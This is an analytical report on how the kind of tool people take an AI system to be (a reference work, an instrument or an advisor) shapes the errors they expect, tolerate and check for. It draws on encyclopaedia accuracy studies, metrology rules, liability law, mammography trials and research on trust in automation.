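# How the kind of tool people take an AI to be affects the errors they accept

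## What counts as an error in a reference work, an instrument and an advisor

People who start using an AI system usually have some idea of what sort of thing it is. Most of them have spent years looking things up, reading meters and asking colleagues, and have learned to treat mistakes differently in each case. A tool category is the familiar kind of thing that a user takes an AI system to be. A reference work is a source people consult for settled facts, such as an encyclopaedia, a database or, as many users see it, a search engine. An instrument is a device that gives a reading or an alarm, and whose accuracy people can state and test in advance. An advisor offers judgements or recommendations, which the user weighs against their own view.

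Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for a paracetamol dose for a five-year-old, and it answers 250 mg where the leaflet in the packet gives 240 mg. If the nurse treats the answer as an encyclopaedia entry, it is wrong because it does not match the published figure. If the nurse treats it as a meter reading, it is about 4 per cent too high, and whether that is an error depends on the meter's permitted margin. If the nurse treats it as a colleague's opinion, it is probably fine, because a competent colleague might round to a convenient number. The nurse would worry more about a colleague who forgot to ask whether the child had already had a dose that morning.

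The answer is the same each time, so framing could change which errors people accept. Framing means changing how a system is named, described or displayed without changing its outputs.

### Reference works

Encyclopaedias do not state their error rates, so outsiders have had to estimate them. The best-known attempt is a comparison of Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica that the science journal Nature published in December 2005. Its news staff sent 50 pairs of science entries from the two websites to subject experts, without telling them which entry came from which encyclopaedia, and got 42 usable reviews back. The experts looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. The staff counted 162 of these in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry against three. Serious errors, such as misinterpreting an important concept, were much rarer, at four in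 each encyclopaedia. The worst pair of entries was on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, where a historian found 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. Some were as small as calling him the fourteenth child in his family instead of the thirteenth.

Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) called for a full retraction of Nature's comparison. It said that one reviewer had marked omissions in a 6,000-word article on lipids after seeing only its 350-word introduction, and that other texts came from a yearbook or an encyclopaedia for students. It also said that Nature had accepted its reviewers' criticisms without checking them, including an objection to "Crotone", the preferred spelling of an Italian town's name. Nature (2006) rejected the accusations and stood by the comparison as fair.

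The complaint about excerpts looks sound, and it probably means that 123 is too high. The number still isn't near zero, since Britannica corrected the errors it accepted and pointed out that it had never claimed to be free of them. Nature and Britannica also disagreed about what counts as an error. A reviewer wanted the chemical equation in the article on the Haber-Bosch process, and Nature counted its absence as an omission. Britannica's editors thought a description in words was enough for a general reader, and regarded leaving out the equation as an editorial judgement. The two sets of professionals could not agree on the count even though reference works have the simplest notion of error of the three categories (the fact is right or it isn't).

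The number of errors per entry also differs from the rate at which readers encounter errors. Someone who looks up the year of Mendeleev's birth may read one correct sentence and leave. Readers would usually check an entry against its cited sources or a second reference work, but because people use reference works to check other things, it is easy to skip that step, as some lawyers did when they took a chatbot for a search engine.

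### Instruments

A regulator or maker sets the acceptable error for a measuring instrument before the user sees the device. The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines the maximum permissible error as the largest error, relative to a known reference value, that an instrument's specifications or regulations allow. It adds that this limit should not be called a "tolerance". That warning is useful here too, because the limit may differ from the error a user would accept.

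*Non-automatic weighing instruments* (2006), model rules from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), sets the limits of error for scales. Every scale belongs to one of four accuracy classes and bears its class symbol. The limits are multiples of a unit called the verification scale interval, or *e*. A class III ("medium accuracy") scale may be wrong by half of *e* for loads up to 500 *e*, by one *e* up to 2,000 *e*, and by one and a half *e* up to 10,000 *e*.

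The rules give the example of a scale with a capacity of 15 kg, on which *e* is 1 g for loads up to 2 kg. A 1 kg bag of flour is therefore 1,000 *e*, and the scale may be out by 1 g either way when an inspector first tests it. Once the scale is in service, the limit doubles to 2 g, or 0.2 per cent of the bag. By law, an error is acceptable up to that limit, beyond which the scale is faulty.

The limit applies to every weighing, so a good average does not make up for one bad reading. The inspector checks the scale with standard weights whose own error may be no more than a third of the limit, and the shopper normally checks nothing. If a scale has an automatic tilt sensor, the sensor must block the printout and either switch off the display or raise an alarm when the scale is too far from level. A chatbot's published benchmark score is an average over a set of questions, so it does not limit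 how wrong any one answer, such as a dose, may be.

Courts have had to distinguish instruments from reference works because the distinction affects who pays for harm. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Sneed, 1991), a US federal appeals court considered the case of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms. The court held that the American publisher owed them nothing. The publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy, and strict liability, under which a maker pays even if it took every care, covers products and not ideas. The plaintiffs' best argument was that courts already treated aeronautical charts as products. Sneed replied that a chart is a technical tool, much like a compass, whereas the mushroom book was like a book on how to use a compass. The opinion also cites a precedent close to the nurse's case,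 in which a remedy in a nursing textbook harmed a nursing student and the publisher was not liable.

European law now makes a similar distinction. The European Parliament and Council's directive on *liability for defective products* (2024) counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but not information, such as the content of an e-book. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, *Liability for defective products*. A wrong dose from a chatbot is hard to classify, because the software is a product but the sentence on the screen looks a lot like information.

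### Advisors

An advisor can turn out to be wrong without having made a blameworthy error. In the United Kingdom, the test for negligence in diagnosis or treatment is whether the doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, as Gatehouse Chambers' *Invitation to treat?* (2023) explains. In the UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not prescribed anti-inflammatory drugs to a patient with chest pains, or discussed them with him, because in her professional judgement they were not appropriate. Some doctors would have prescribed them, according to expert evidence summarised by the Law Society of Scotland, but a responsible body of opinion supported her, and two Scottish courts held that she had not been negligent. So two doctors can give the same patient opposite advice without either being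 at fault, whereas if two scales give different weights for the same object, at least one of them is in error.

Advisors seldom publish an accuracy figure. People check advice by comparing it with what they already think or by getting a second opinion. Breast screening is a rare case where second opinions are routine and somebody later counts the results. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The two radiologists without AI detected 73.8 per cent of the cancers. Radiologists with AI support, which sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas, detected 80.5 per cent.

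Two specialists working without AI therefore missed more than a quarter of the cancers. This is not a general error rate for doctors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cites an estimate that about 5 per cent of American adults in outpatient care receive a wrong, late or missed diagnosis, which is a different measure from the share of existing cancers that a reader misses. Sánchez also notes that when an unaided clinician errs, an identifiable, licensed person can be held accountable, while with AI support the responsibility is spread across developers, the institutions that deploy the system, and its users.

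### Misses, false alarms and the trouble with a single error rate

The same trial gives a full set of counts for the women whose images radiologists read without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many women the radiologists called back for further tests and how many of those had cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds the cancers found after a normal screening result. The remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

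| | Cancer | No cancer found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called back | 262 | 765 (false alarms) | 1,027 |
| Not called back | 93 (misses) | 51,752 | 51,845 |
| Total | 355 | 52,517 | 52,872 |

A miss is a failure to report something that is there, and a false alarm is a report of something that is not there. Recall is the share of real cases that the reader or system finds, here 262 out of 355, or 73.8 per cent. (Screening staff also use "recall" to mean calling a woman back.) Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 262 out of 1,027, or 25.5 per cent. Counting all 93 missed tumours as errors is a little unfair to the radiologists, because some may have been invisible on the day or may not have existed yet.

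The radiologists' error rate depends on which women are counted. They were wrong about 858 of all 52,872 women, or 1.6 per cent, but they missed 26 per cent of the cancers, and about three-quarters of the women they called back did not have cancer. The 1.6 per cent figure is the least informative, since a reader who never called anybody back would miss all 355 cancers and still be wrong about only 0.7 per cent of the women. A person who says in a survey that they would accept "5 per cent errors" from a medical AI could mean any of these rates.

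In an encyclopaedia, an omission resembles a miss and a false statement resembles a false alarm. Nature counted the two together.

### Relying and checking

Reliance means acting on a system's output. Overreliance is following the output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. The nurse overrelies on the chatbot if it returns 2,400 mg instead of the correct 240 mg and the nurse measures that out. If the chatbot returns 240 mg but the nurse gives a smaller dose from memory, the nurse underrelies on it and the child stays feverish. Verification is checking an output against something other than the system that produced it. The nurse can verify the dose by reading the leaflet or asking the pharmacist, but not by asking the same chatbot again.

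Sánchez proposes a continuum of reliance among clinicians. At one end, they form their own hypotheses before consulting the AI, treat its output as one item of evidence and look into any disagreement. At the other, the output anchors their judgement and they defer to it when they disagree. Sánchez has not observed these extremes as types of people, but the first matches how people are supposed to treat an advisor.

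The categories overlap. A laboratory analyser supplies data that the clinician interprets, as Sánchez points out, whereas an AI diagnostic system supplies the interpretation. Someone who reads its output like a gauge accepts a judgement without realising it is one.

Visitors to a library enquiry desk want a fact, as from a reference work, but rely on a person to decide where to look and when to give up, as with an advisor. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) reviews a 1986 study in which Hernon and McClure sent library-science students to pose as ordinary users at 26 American libraries. The students asked 390 factual and bibliographic questions and got 241 correct answers (62 per cent). Earlier studies of the same kind had found accuracy rates of 50 per cent or a little more, and Hernon and McClure proposed a "55 percent rule".

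Wrong information made up 64 per cent of the failures and a plain "don't know" 20 per cent, and in most of the rest the staff said that the library had no suitable source. So about a quarter of all the enquiries ended in a wrong answer. Every failure counts alike by the standards of a reference work, but most people would think better of an advisor who admitted ignorance than of one who made a confident mistake. The 62 per cent score also comes from hard questions, all about government documents, and Tewell agrees with a critic who argued that routine enquiries would have raised it dramatically.

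### Expected and tolerated error

Librarians met these studies "first with shock, then with denial", a phrase Tewell quotes. Michael Twidale, an information scientist, told Nature that people would be shocked at the number of errors in Britannica. In both cases, the shock comes from a count of errors higher than people had assumed.

The expected error rate is how often the user believes the system is wrong. The tolerated error rate is the highest error rate the user would accept. The two can vary independently, and neither has to match the real rate. One nurse may expect a chatbot to get 1 dose in 100 wrong and accept up to 5. Another may expect 10 wrong doses in 100 but accept only 2, and will probably stop using it. If the chatbot actually gets 7 in 100 wrong, the first nurse keeps using a system that makes more errors than that nurse would accept.

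The error rate people expect and the rate they will accept are easy to confuse because a change in either can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a hospital renames its chatbot "the drug encyclopaedia" and nurses begin to check half as many of its answers. They may now believe that it makes fewer mistakes, in which case showing them the real error rate should make them check more again. Or they may expect as many mistakes as before but mind them less, in which case they would learn nothing new from the real rate. A researcher could not distinguish these explanations using only a log of how often the nurses checked, and would have to ask them both how many errors they expect and how many they would accept.

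## How an assumed category could change the errors people accept

A new name for a chatbot could make nurses check it less if they treat it like other things with that name. They might carry over an estimate of how often it is wrong, a belief about what a single mistake means, or a habit of not questioning its answers. Psychologists have studied each of these, mostly with shoppers, factory machines and fact-checking software. They rarely compared reference works, instruments and advisors directly, so we have to infer to some extent how their results apply to tool categories.

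### Learning what a new thing is

In *What Is It?*, Moreau, Markman and Lehmann (2001) studied how people make sense of an unfamiliar product, using the digital camera, which none of the 40 students in a pretest had seen or used. They showed 128 other undergraduates two advertisements for the same digital camera, with the same photograph and description. One headline compared it to a camera and the other to a scanner, and the order varied. The students then marked on a plan of an electronics shop where they would look first for the product.

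Among students who answered after seeing one advertisement, 74 per cent of those who saw the camera version chose the camera department, compared with 32 per cent of those who saw the scanner version. The first advertisement still had more influence among students who answered after seeing both. In that group, 59 per cent chose cameras if the camera version came first, and 35 per cent if it came second.

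Moreau and colleagues explain this as a transfer of knowledge. People think of a familiar category, match its parts to the new object's (shutter button to button, flash to flash) and fill in the rest from what they already know. Once they picture the new object as a film camera, they find less to match when it is then compared to a scanner, because film cameras and scanners have little in common.

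Students who classed the product as a camera expected sharper pictures than those who classed it as a computer accessory. They picked which of three prints of a flowering tree, from blurred (1) to sharp (3), best matched what the product would produce. The camera group averaged about 1.8 and the accessory group about 1.4. By analogy, a nurse who hears an AI called an "encyclopaedia" might assume it has an encyclopaedia's error rate. However, the students chose the category themselves, so some may have called the product a camera because they already expected sharp pictures.

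A second experiment, with 83 students, suggests a way to limit the transfer. This time, the advertisements said that people took pictures with the product as they would with a camera and processed them as they would with a scanner. After students had seen both advertisements, the order still changed their choice of department by 26 percentage points, about the same as before, although with fewer students the difference was not statistically significant. But when students chose a department after one advertisement and then saw the other, their choice no longer predicted the quality they expected (correlation −0.04, against 0.34 in the first experiment). So a company that told users to search its chatbot as they would an encyclopaedia, but check its answers as they would a colleague's advice, might keep the encyclopaedia label without leading users to expect an encyclopaedia's accuracy.

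Labels probably have less influence on people who have used chatbots for years than on students who had never seen a digital camera.

### What a single error means

Two people can expect the same number of errors but react quite differently to the first one. Someone who believes that machines work either perfectly or not at all will give a single error a lot of weight. This belief is called the perfect automation schema, and the idea goes back to Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), who compared how nearly 275 students relied on automated and human aids in a visual detection task.

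Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, tested a questionnaire that splits the schema into two factors, high expectations and all-or-none thinking. Merritt, who co-wrote the questionnaire, gives sample items in a later paper, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019). One for high expectations is "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions", and one for all-or-none thinking is "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken".

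In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with automated aids that made mistakes, and reported how much they trusted the aids. The two factors were only weakly related. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors, but high expectations did not predict this loss. Someone can expect 99 correct answers in 100 and still accept the wrong one, so disappointment alone doesn't seem to explain why people lose trust in a machine.

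People with high expectations expect a low error rate, whereas all-or-none thinking pushes the rate they tolerate towards zero. All-or-none thinking suits instruments best, because a scale whose error exceeds the legal limit is faulty, but few people would call a doctor broken after one wrong diagnosis. However, the questionnaire measures differences between people, which does not show that calling a chatbot an instrument would make the same person think in all-or-none terms. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues also note that answers to items meant to measure the same factor did not agree well with one another. Their revised version was more consistent, but it predicted people's trust and willingness to rely on a system only about as well as the old one.

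### Grounds for trust

Users also need some reason to trust a system before they have seen it work. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later models build on, describes three. Performance is what the system does and how well it has done it so far. Process is how it works and whether that suits the task. Purpose is why its designers built it. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) gives the example of a worker near a robot, who may trust it because it moves with enough control (performance), because it has good collision detection (process) or because its makers meant it to operate without harming anyone (purpose).

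Lucas and colleagues argue that people usually watch a stranger's behaviour before trusting them, but tend to assume from the outset that a machine has a good purpose and works perfectly, and lose that trust once it makes a mistake. Their example is ChatGPT, which many users trusted before they discovered that it invented citations. Lucas and colleagues also think that Lee and See's model needs revising for systems that converse, because Lee and See were thinking mainly of mechanical automation.

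People who have no experience with a tool could use its category name to decide whether to trust it. "Encyclopaedia" suggests a process, with editors and sources, "meter" suggests tested performance, and "advisor" suggests the purpose of helping the person asking. Although Lee and See do not match process, performance and purpose to these categories, they do describe trust based on category membership. For example, people trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the job. Lee and See warn that such trust is fragile because it can collapse when something turns out not to belong to its category. If so, an invented source should damage trust in a "drug encyclopaedia" more than a wrong figure would, because real encyclopaedias contain wrong figures, while an invented source suggests that there was no editor.

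There is some evidence that the way a robot is described can change what people's trust in it depends on. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) paired 118 participants with a simulated robot that looked for threats in 24 street scenes. Half the participants read that it analysed physical evidence, such as weapons picked up by sensors, which the researchers liken to reading a meter. The other half read that it analysed psychological cues, such as facial expressions. Participants' scores on several questionnaires about attitudes to robots and similar traits predicted their trust better in the psychological version. This may mean that people agree less about how far to trust an advisor than an instrument. But the descriptions also changed the evidence the robot supposedly used, and reading faces is harder than detecting metal, which could also explain the result.

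### Presumptions about machines and speakers

Some presumptions apply to machines or conversation in general. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues study the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that machines perform better than humans. Li, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) as a tendency to see automation as safer and more trustworthy than people. The heuristic should lead people to expect fewer errors from anything that looks like a machine, especially an instrument.

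The word "machine" doesn't reliably make people expect fewer errors. *Machine heuristic* (2024) used three surveys totalling 1,129 people to develop a scale for the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging a tool by what one associates with machines. It found that those associations include "expert" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous". In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested reactions to fact-checkers on 291 American adults. Trust depended on both a positive form of the heuristic (algorithms are more objective and precise) and a negative one (they lack human judgement). In an experiment with 526 people, *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism* (2026) found that crediting a fact-check to AI made it no more effective than crediting it to a human, even among strong believers in the heuristic. *Prior beliefs & automated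 fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) found that people's default assumptions about an automated fact-checker's accuracy varied widely.

The other presumption comes from conversation. According to truth-default theory, people do not consider whether a message is true unless something prompts them to. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies the theory to AI, beginning with students who used references that an AI had made up. People lean towards belief even when researchers ask them to judge whether a message is true. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, human participants judged 59 to 64 per cent of messages to be true, although their judgements were only about as accurate as chance (50 to 53 per cent).

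People can extend this presumption to a chatbot because, as In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* points out, they deal with it through the same channel that they use for human conversation. The research doesn't apply exactly, since much of it concerns lies, and a chatbot can be wrong without lying. Users who rely on the machine heuristic expect few errors and could give a figure if asked, whereas users who presume truth have no figure in mind. This difference matters for research because a survey question about error rates would itself prompt users who presume truth to start doubting.

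### When a check is worth making

A simple model of the decision to verify an answer makes it easier to compare these ideas. Let *p* be the user's expected error rate, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, *c* the cost of checking and *d* the chance that a check catches an error. Without a check, the user expects to lose *p × L* on average. With one, they pay *c* and still lose *p × (1 − d) × L*, because some errors get through. Checking is cheaper when

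*p × d × L > c*

or, put differently, when *p* is greater than *c ÷ (d × L)*.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a library is open today. A wrong answer would send them on a wasted 50-minute trip, so *L* = 50. Checking the library's website takes one minute (*c* = 1) and exposes four in five wrong answers (*d* = 0.8), because the site is sometimes out of date. The threshold is 1 ÷ (0.8 × 50), or 2.5 per cent. A user who assumes the chatbot is wrong 1 per cent of the time expects a check to save 0.4 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes, so they skip it. A user who assumes it is wrong 10 per cent of the time expects a check to save 4 minutes, so they check.

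Both users are acting sensibly given what they believe. But if the real error rate is 7 per cent, the first user loses an average of 3.5 minutes per question, and checking would have reduced the total time lost to 1.7 minutes. Automation researchers call checking too little "complacency". Merritt and colleagues explain that some of these researchers define "too little" relative to an optimal rate. They also explain that checking less can be rational when a system is very reliable and other work needs attention, so a low rate of checking doesn't prove overreliance.

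The model leaves out the possibility that a check misleads the user, for example if an outdated website persuades them to reject a correct answer. It also treats all errors alike, although omissions are often harder to catch than false statements. If the chatbot gives the normal opening hours but omits a closure for building work, checking each sentence of its answer may reveal nothing wrong. Somebody who treats the chatbot as an advisor might ask what else could stop them getting in, which would raise *d*.

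### Where the category enters the calculation

An assumed category most obviously affects *p*, the error rate a user expects. If the name "encyclopaedia" lowers that rate from 10 to 1 per cent, the library check is no longer worthwhile.

A category can also change *L*, which includes any blame the user expects as well as the direct harm. If half of a loss of 50 is blame, and the user thinks the maker will take it, *L* falls to 25 and the threshold rises to 5 per cent. This applies most naturally to an instrument with a guaranteed accuracy, but it could also apply to an advisor. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, which was really the same controller. The pattern of their decisions differed somewhat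 between the two, and one proposed explanation was that people feel solely responsible when they work with a machine but share responsibility with a human partner. If so, presenting an AI as a colleague could make users check it less, even though they are supposed to weigh a colleague's advice against their own view.

The cost of checking, *c*, includes awkwardness as well as time. Looking up a fact in a second reference work is ordinary, but getting a second opinion without telling an advisor can feel rude. If that feeling makes a one-minute check seem as burdensome as a two-minute one, the threshold again doubles to 5 per cent. A change of name can affect only how burdensome a check seems. A page layout that puts sources next to each claim may also make checking faster, so it is harder to tell whether the category caused any extra checking.

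Finally, a category might change the tolerated error rate itself. The model gives a benchmark for that rate if the user has an alternative. Suppose that telephoning the library takes three minutes and always gives the right answer. Using the chatbot without checking takes 50*p* minutes on average, so it is better than telephoning only while its error rate is below 6 per cent. With a check each time, it takes 1 + 10*p* minutes on average and is better up to 20 per cent. A quick check therefore more than triples the error rate that the user can reasonably accept.

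People may decide which errors to accept based on what they think that kind of tool should be. Someone who sees a chatbot as an instrument, and believes faulty instruments should be thrown away, might give up on it after one error, even if it is wrong only 2 per cent of the time and still saves them time. Such a person would be more likely to stop using the chatbot than to check it more often.

### Rival explanations

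Even if people who call their AI system an encyclopaedia check it less than people who call it an advisor, that would not show that the category made the difference, because the two groups may use it for different things. If the first group asks about film stars and the second about chest pains, the stakes alone could explain the gap. In the library example, reducing the loss from 50 minutes to 5 raises the threshold from 2.5 to 25 per cent.

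Past experience may also explain the errors people accept, and it could reverse the order of cause and effect. A user who has seen few errors may check less and, for the same reason, start to think of the system as an encyclopaedia. Experience can also be out of date. Liao suggested to Penn State that fact-checking programs should teach people what AI is good at instead of letting them rely on old ideas about machines.

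Fluent text may make people less critical, whatever kind of tool they take the AI to be. *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* cites a 1999 study by Reber and Schwarz, who found that people tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easier to process. It seems reasonable to guess that polished prose has the same effect, though being easy to perceive is not quite the same as being well written.

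The most mundane explanation is that people in a hurry skip checks. A result from Merritt and colleagues counts slightly against this as a full explanation. They asked 475 people how often they would monitor automated systems in imaginary situations with a heavy workload. People's attitudes to monitoring predicted their answers, but their attitudes to using automation to lighten the workload did not significantly predict them. However, checking an imaginary system takes no time, and people with real deadlines may behave differently.

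Experiments can separate these explanations if the system's answers stay the same while one other thing changes.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Category changes expected error | A new label changes users' error estimates, and its effect on checking disappears once they know the real rate |
| Category changes blame | The label affects checking until everyone knows who will answer for a mistake |
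| Category changes the perceived cost of checking | The label changes how awkward or laborious the same check seems |
| Category changes tolerated error | Users who know the same real error rate and have the same alternatives still accept different rates under different labels |
| Stakes | Differences between labels disappear when everyone does the same task with the same consequences |
| Past experience | The errors users have already met predict their checking, and the label adds nothing |
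| Fluent text | Users check a clumsily worded answer more than a polished one with the same content, under every label |
| Convenience | Checking rises when it takes less time, by the same amount under every label |

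## What users take AI systems to be

The customs around encyclopaedias or meters can carry over to a chatbot only if people think of it as one. The least biased way to find out is to ask them before suggesting any category. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,000 Americans a month, in 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, on the best metaphor for how AI works. People completed the sentence "AI is like" in their own words and gave a reason. Software grouped the 11,790 usable answers by meaning, and the researchers merged these groups by hand into 20. The groups most relevant to this report follow.

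| Metaphor | Share of answers | Nearest tool category |
|---|---|---|
| Tool (calculator, engine, hammer) | 10% | Instrument, in part |
| Brain | 10% | None |
| Search engine | 9% | Reference work |
| Assistant | 8% | None |
| Robot | 8% | None |
| Computer | 7% | None |
| Library or encyclopaedia | 5% | Reference work |
| Teacher, professor or mentor | 3% | Advisor |
| Friend | 2% | Advisor, in part |

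Search engines and libraries account for 14 per cent of the answers, so the reference work is the best supported of the three categories. Even if every answer of "hammer" is counted as an instrument and every answer of "friend" as an advisor, the three categories cover only about 30 per cent of the answers. That probably understates how many people use AI in these ways, because the question was about how AI works, and someone who compares it to a brain may still use it to look things up. The question also covered AI in general, including image generators, which one person compared to a painter.

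Some answers included an estimate of accuracy. One person compared AI to a professor, "because it always has the answer", and another to an uncle who is right half the time. Both are advisors, but the implied error rates are 0 and 50 per cent. We therefore need to know what sort of advisor someone has in mind to tell how many errors they expect.

Demographics and experience with AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in how much people trusted it, and adding the metaphors and their tone raised this to 21 per cent. However, the metaphors that best predicted trust and willingness to use AI were "god", "brain" and "thief" (the last negatively), none of which is a reference work, an instrument or an advisor.

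Over the period, people also became more likely to describe AI as a teacher, friend or assistant, and less likely to describe it as a computer or search engine. Cheng and colleagues scored the wording of each answer for warmth and competence. Warmth rose by 41 per cent, while competence fell by 8 per cent. People may therefore have moved towards seeing AI as an advisor without thinking it more capable. The last answers date from August 2024, and both the systems and people's experience of them have changed a lot since.

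### What regular users compare AI search to

Interviews reach fewer people but let them explain what they mean. For *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025), Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues interviewed 16 people who regularly searched for information with chatbots. The researchers also watched them do four searches: substituting an ingredient in a recipe, exploring an art movement, choosing an e-mail service and identifying a mushroom.

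Six of the 16 compared the chatbots to people, including junior assistants, experts, coworkers and salesmen. More compared them to other technologies, such as digital assistants and phone autocomplete. Some saw a chatbot as a more powerful search engine, while others thought the two could not be compared.

One participant called ChatGPT and Copilot entry-level assistants and drew a rule from that: "I have to double-check everything". The category a person assumes is supposed to guide their checking in this way, but this is one person's account of their own behaviour, and people don't always check as much as they say.

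Participants also held contradictory ideas. One said that a chatbot calculates which word is likely to come next, but later said that it looks up the question in a database and assembles a response. The first description gives no reason to expect true answers, while the second describes something close to a reference work. Eleven of the 16 participants could not say clearly how the data, the model and their own question combined to produce a reply. The participants came from the researchers' own contacts, and nearly all of those who gave their background were in design or computer science, so the general public is unlikely to have a clearer picture.

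### Tool, assistant or advisor

Liu, Ma and Yao (2026), in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, gave people a list of roles and let them choose freely from it. The 345 participants, students on an online MBA course, imagined they were buying noise-cancelling headphones. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see an ordinary page of search results, an AI-written summary or a chatbot conversation, all with the same products. After choosing a pair, the students ticked every role they thought the system played. They also rated its usefulness, its ease of use, their feeling of control and their confidence in choosing a product with it.

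A clustering algorithm then grouped students who had ticked similar roles. Each number in the table's last column is the rise in confidence associated with one extra point on that rating, with the other two ratings held constant. All scales ran from 1 to 5.

| Cluster | Students | Roles they ticked | What predicted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 125 | 79% tool, 26% advisor | Usefulness 0.64, ease of use 0.34, control 0.15 |
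| Assistant | 139 | 100% assistant, 78% tool, 0% advisor | Usefulness 0.58, control 0.15 |
| Advisor | 81 | 100% advisor, 100% assistant, 35% collaborator | Usefulness 0.61, ease of use 0.58 |

Usefulness predicted confidence about equally in every cluster. Ease of use was a strong predictor among people who saw the AI as an advisor, but had no significant effect among those who saw it only as an assistant. This was the only statistically significant difference between clusters in what predicted confidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that control mattered less in the advisor cluster because taking advice means giving up some control. The evidence for that is weak, since the figure for control in that cluster was 0.09, which is not reliably different from 0.15.

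The display also affected the category, with students more likely to see the system as an advisor when it appeared as a chatbot. With ordinary search results, 48 per cent of students fell into the tool cluster and 17 per cent into the advisor cluster. With the chatbot, the shares were 21 and 31 per cent, so more than two-thirds of the students shown the chatbot still did not see it as an advisor.

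The study does not prove that an assumed role changes how people judge a system's answers. The students looked at still pictures, saw no errors, and did not say how often they expected the system to be wrong. Someone can be confident about buying headphones simply because the choice is easy. The list of roles also did not include a reference work or an instrument, unless "tool" covers both.

### What people ask ChatGPT to do

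Conversation records show how people use a chatbot, whatever they might compare it to. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classed about 49 per cent of messages as asking, 40 per cent as doing and 11 per cent as expressing. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which uses the same scheme, describes asking as seeking information or advice, and doing as requesting something that the model mostly creates, such as an e-mail or code. Expressing covers messages that do neither, such as those about the user's feelings.

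*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) applied the scheme to conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Questions about health, finance, current affairs and how to do things mostly counted as asking. Programming, translation and CV writing mostly counted as doing, as did a disproportionate share of conversations about work.

These shares are only indirect evidence of what kind of tool people take ChatGPT to be. "Asking" combines requests for information and advice, so it can't separate people who use ChatGPT as a reference work from those who use it as an advisor. The Australian study's instructions for sorting messages include the example "does ice reduce pimples?" One person might want the established fact, as from a medical encyclopaedia, and another might want to know whether to try it tonight. The AI model that sorts the messages has little besides the wording to tell these uses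 apart.

Users may also treat ChatGPT as a reference work when their request counts as "Doing". Another example in the instructions is a request to draft a report summarising the uses of ChatGPT. The user has asked for a piece of writing, but may well copy the facts in it without checking them.

### The missing assistant, and switching between categories

The three categories leave out the assistant, or junior coworker, which is probably their largest omission. At least 220 of the 345 students in Liu and colleagues' study ticked "assistant", including everyone in two of the clusters. Respondents to Cheng and colleagues' survey saw AI as an assistant more than twice as often as a teacher, and two-fifths of the messages in OpenAI's study were requests for work to be done.

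A manager who delegates a letter to an assistant expects to correct the draft. A mistake in the draft takes a few minutes to fix, but a mistake in the letter that goes out is more serious and is the manager's responsibility. Someone who uses an AI system as an advisor hears an opinion and then makes a decision, whereas someone who uses it as an assistant approves a finished piece of work, which is easy to do without reading it closely.

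Companions are rarer in these data. Friends made up 2 per cent of the metaphors, and probably only some of the 11 per cent of messages classed as "expressing" are companionship. People presumably don't judge a companion mainly on accuracy, except when they ask it about something like chest pains. A survey that offered only a reference work, an instrument and an advisor as options would make many people choose a category that fits them badly.

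It is harder to establish whether one person changes category between tasks, because researchers do not seem to have followed the same people through different tasks and asked each time what the system was to them. People do hold several categories at once, since 78 per cent of the assistant cluster also ticked "tool". In the interviews, people thought chatbots were well suited to summarising common knowledge but not to answering risky questions, and one refused to trust AI about mushrooms because they might be poisonous. These people may have changed category between tasks, but they could just as well have kept the same category and seen that a mistake would do more harm.

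Some chatbots responded to risky questions by sending people to an expert. One participant said of such a reply that the system had done a "spectacular job in like not killing me" but had not completed the task. The participant seemed to apply two standards to the same reply, praising the system as an advisor and faulting it as a reference work.

### Whether the category is a guide to accuracy

People could reliably judge an AI system's accuracy from the kind of tool they take it to be if tools of that kind made errors at similar rates. Nature's comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica suggests that encyclopaedias have fairly similar error rates. Chatbots sold for similar purposes differ far more in how they respond when they lack the information to answer.

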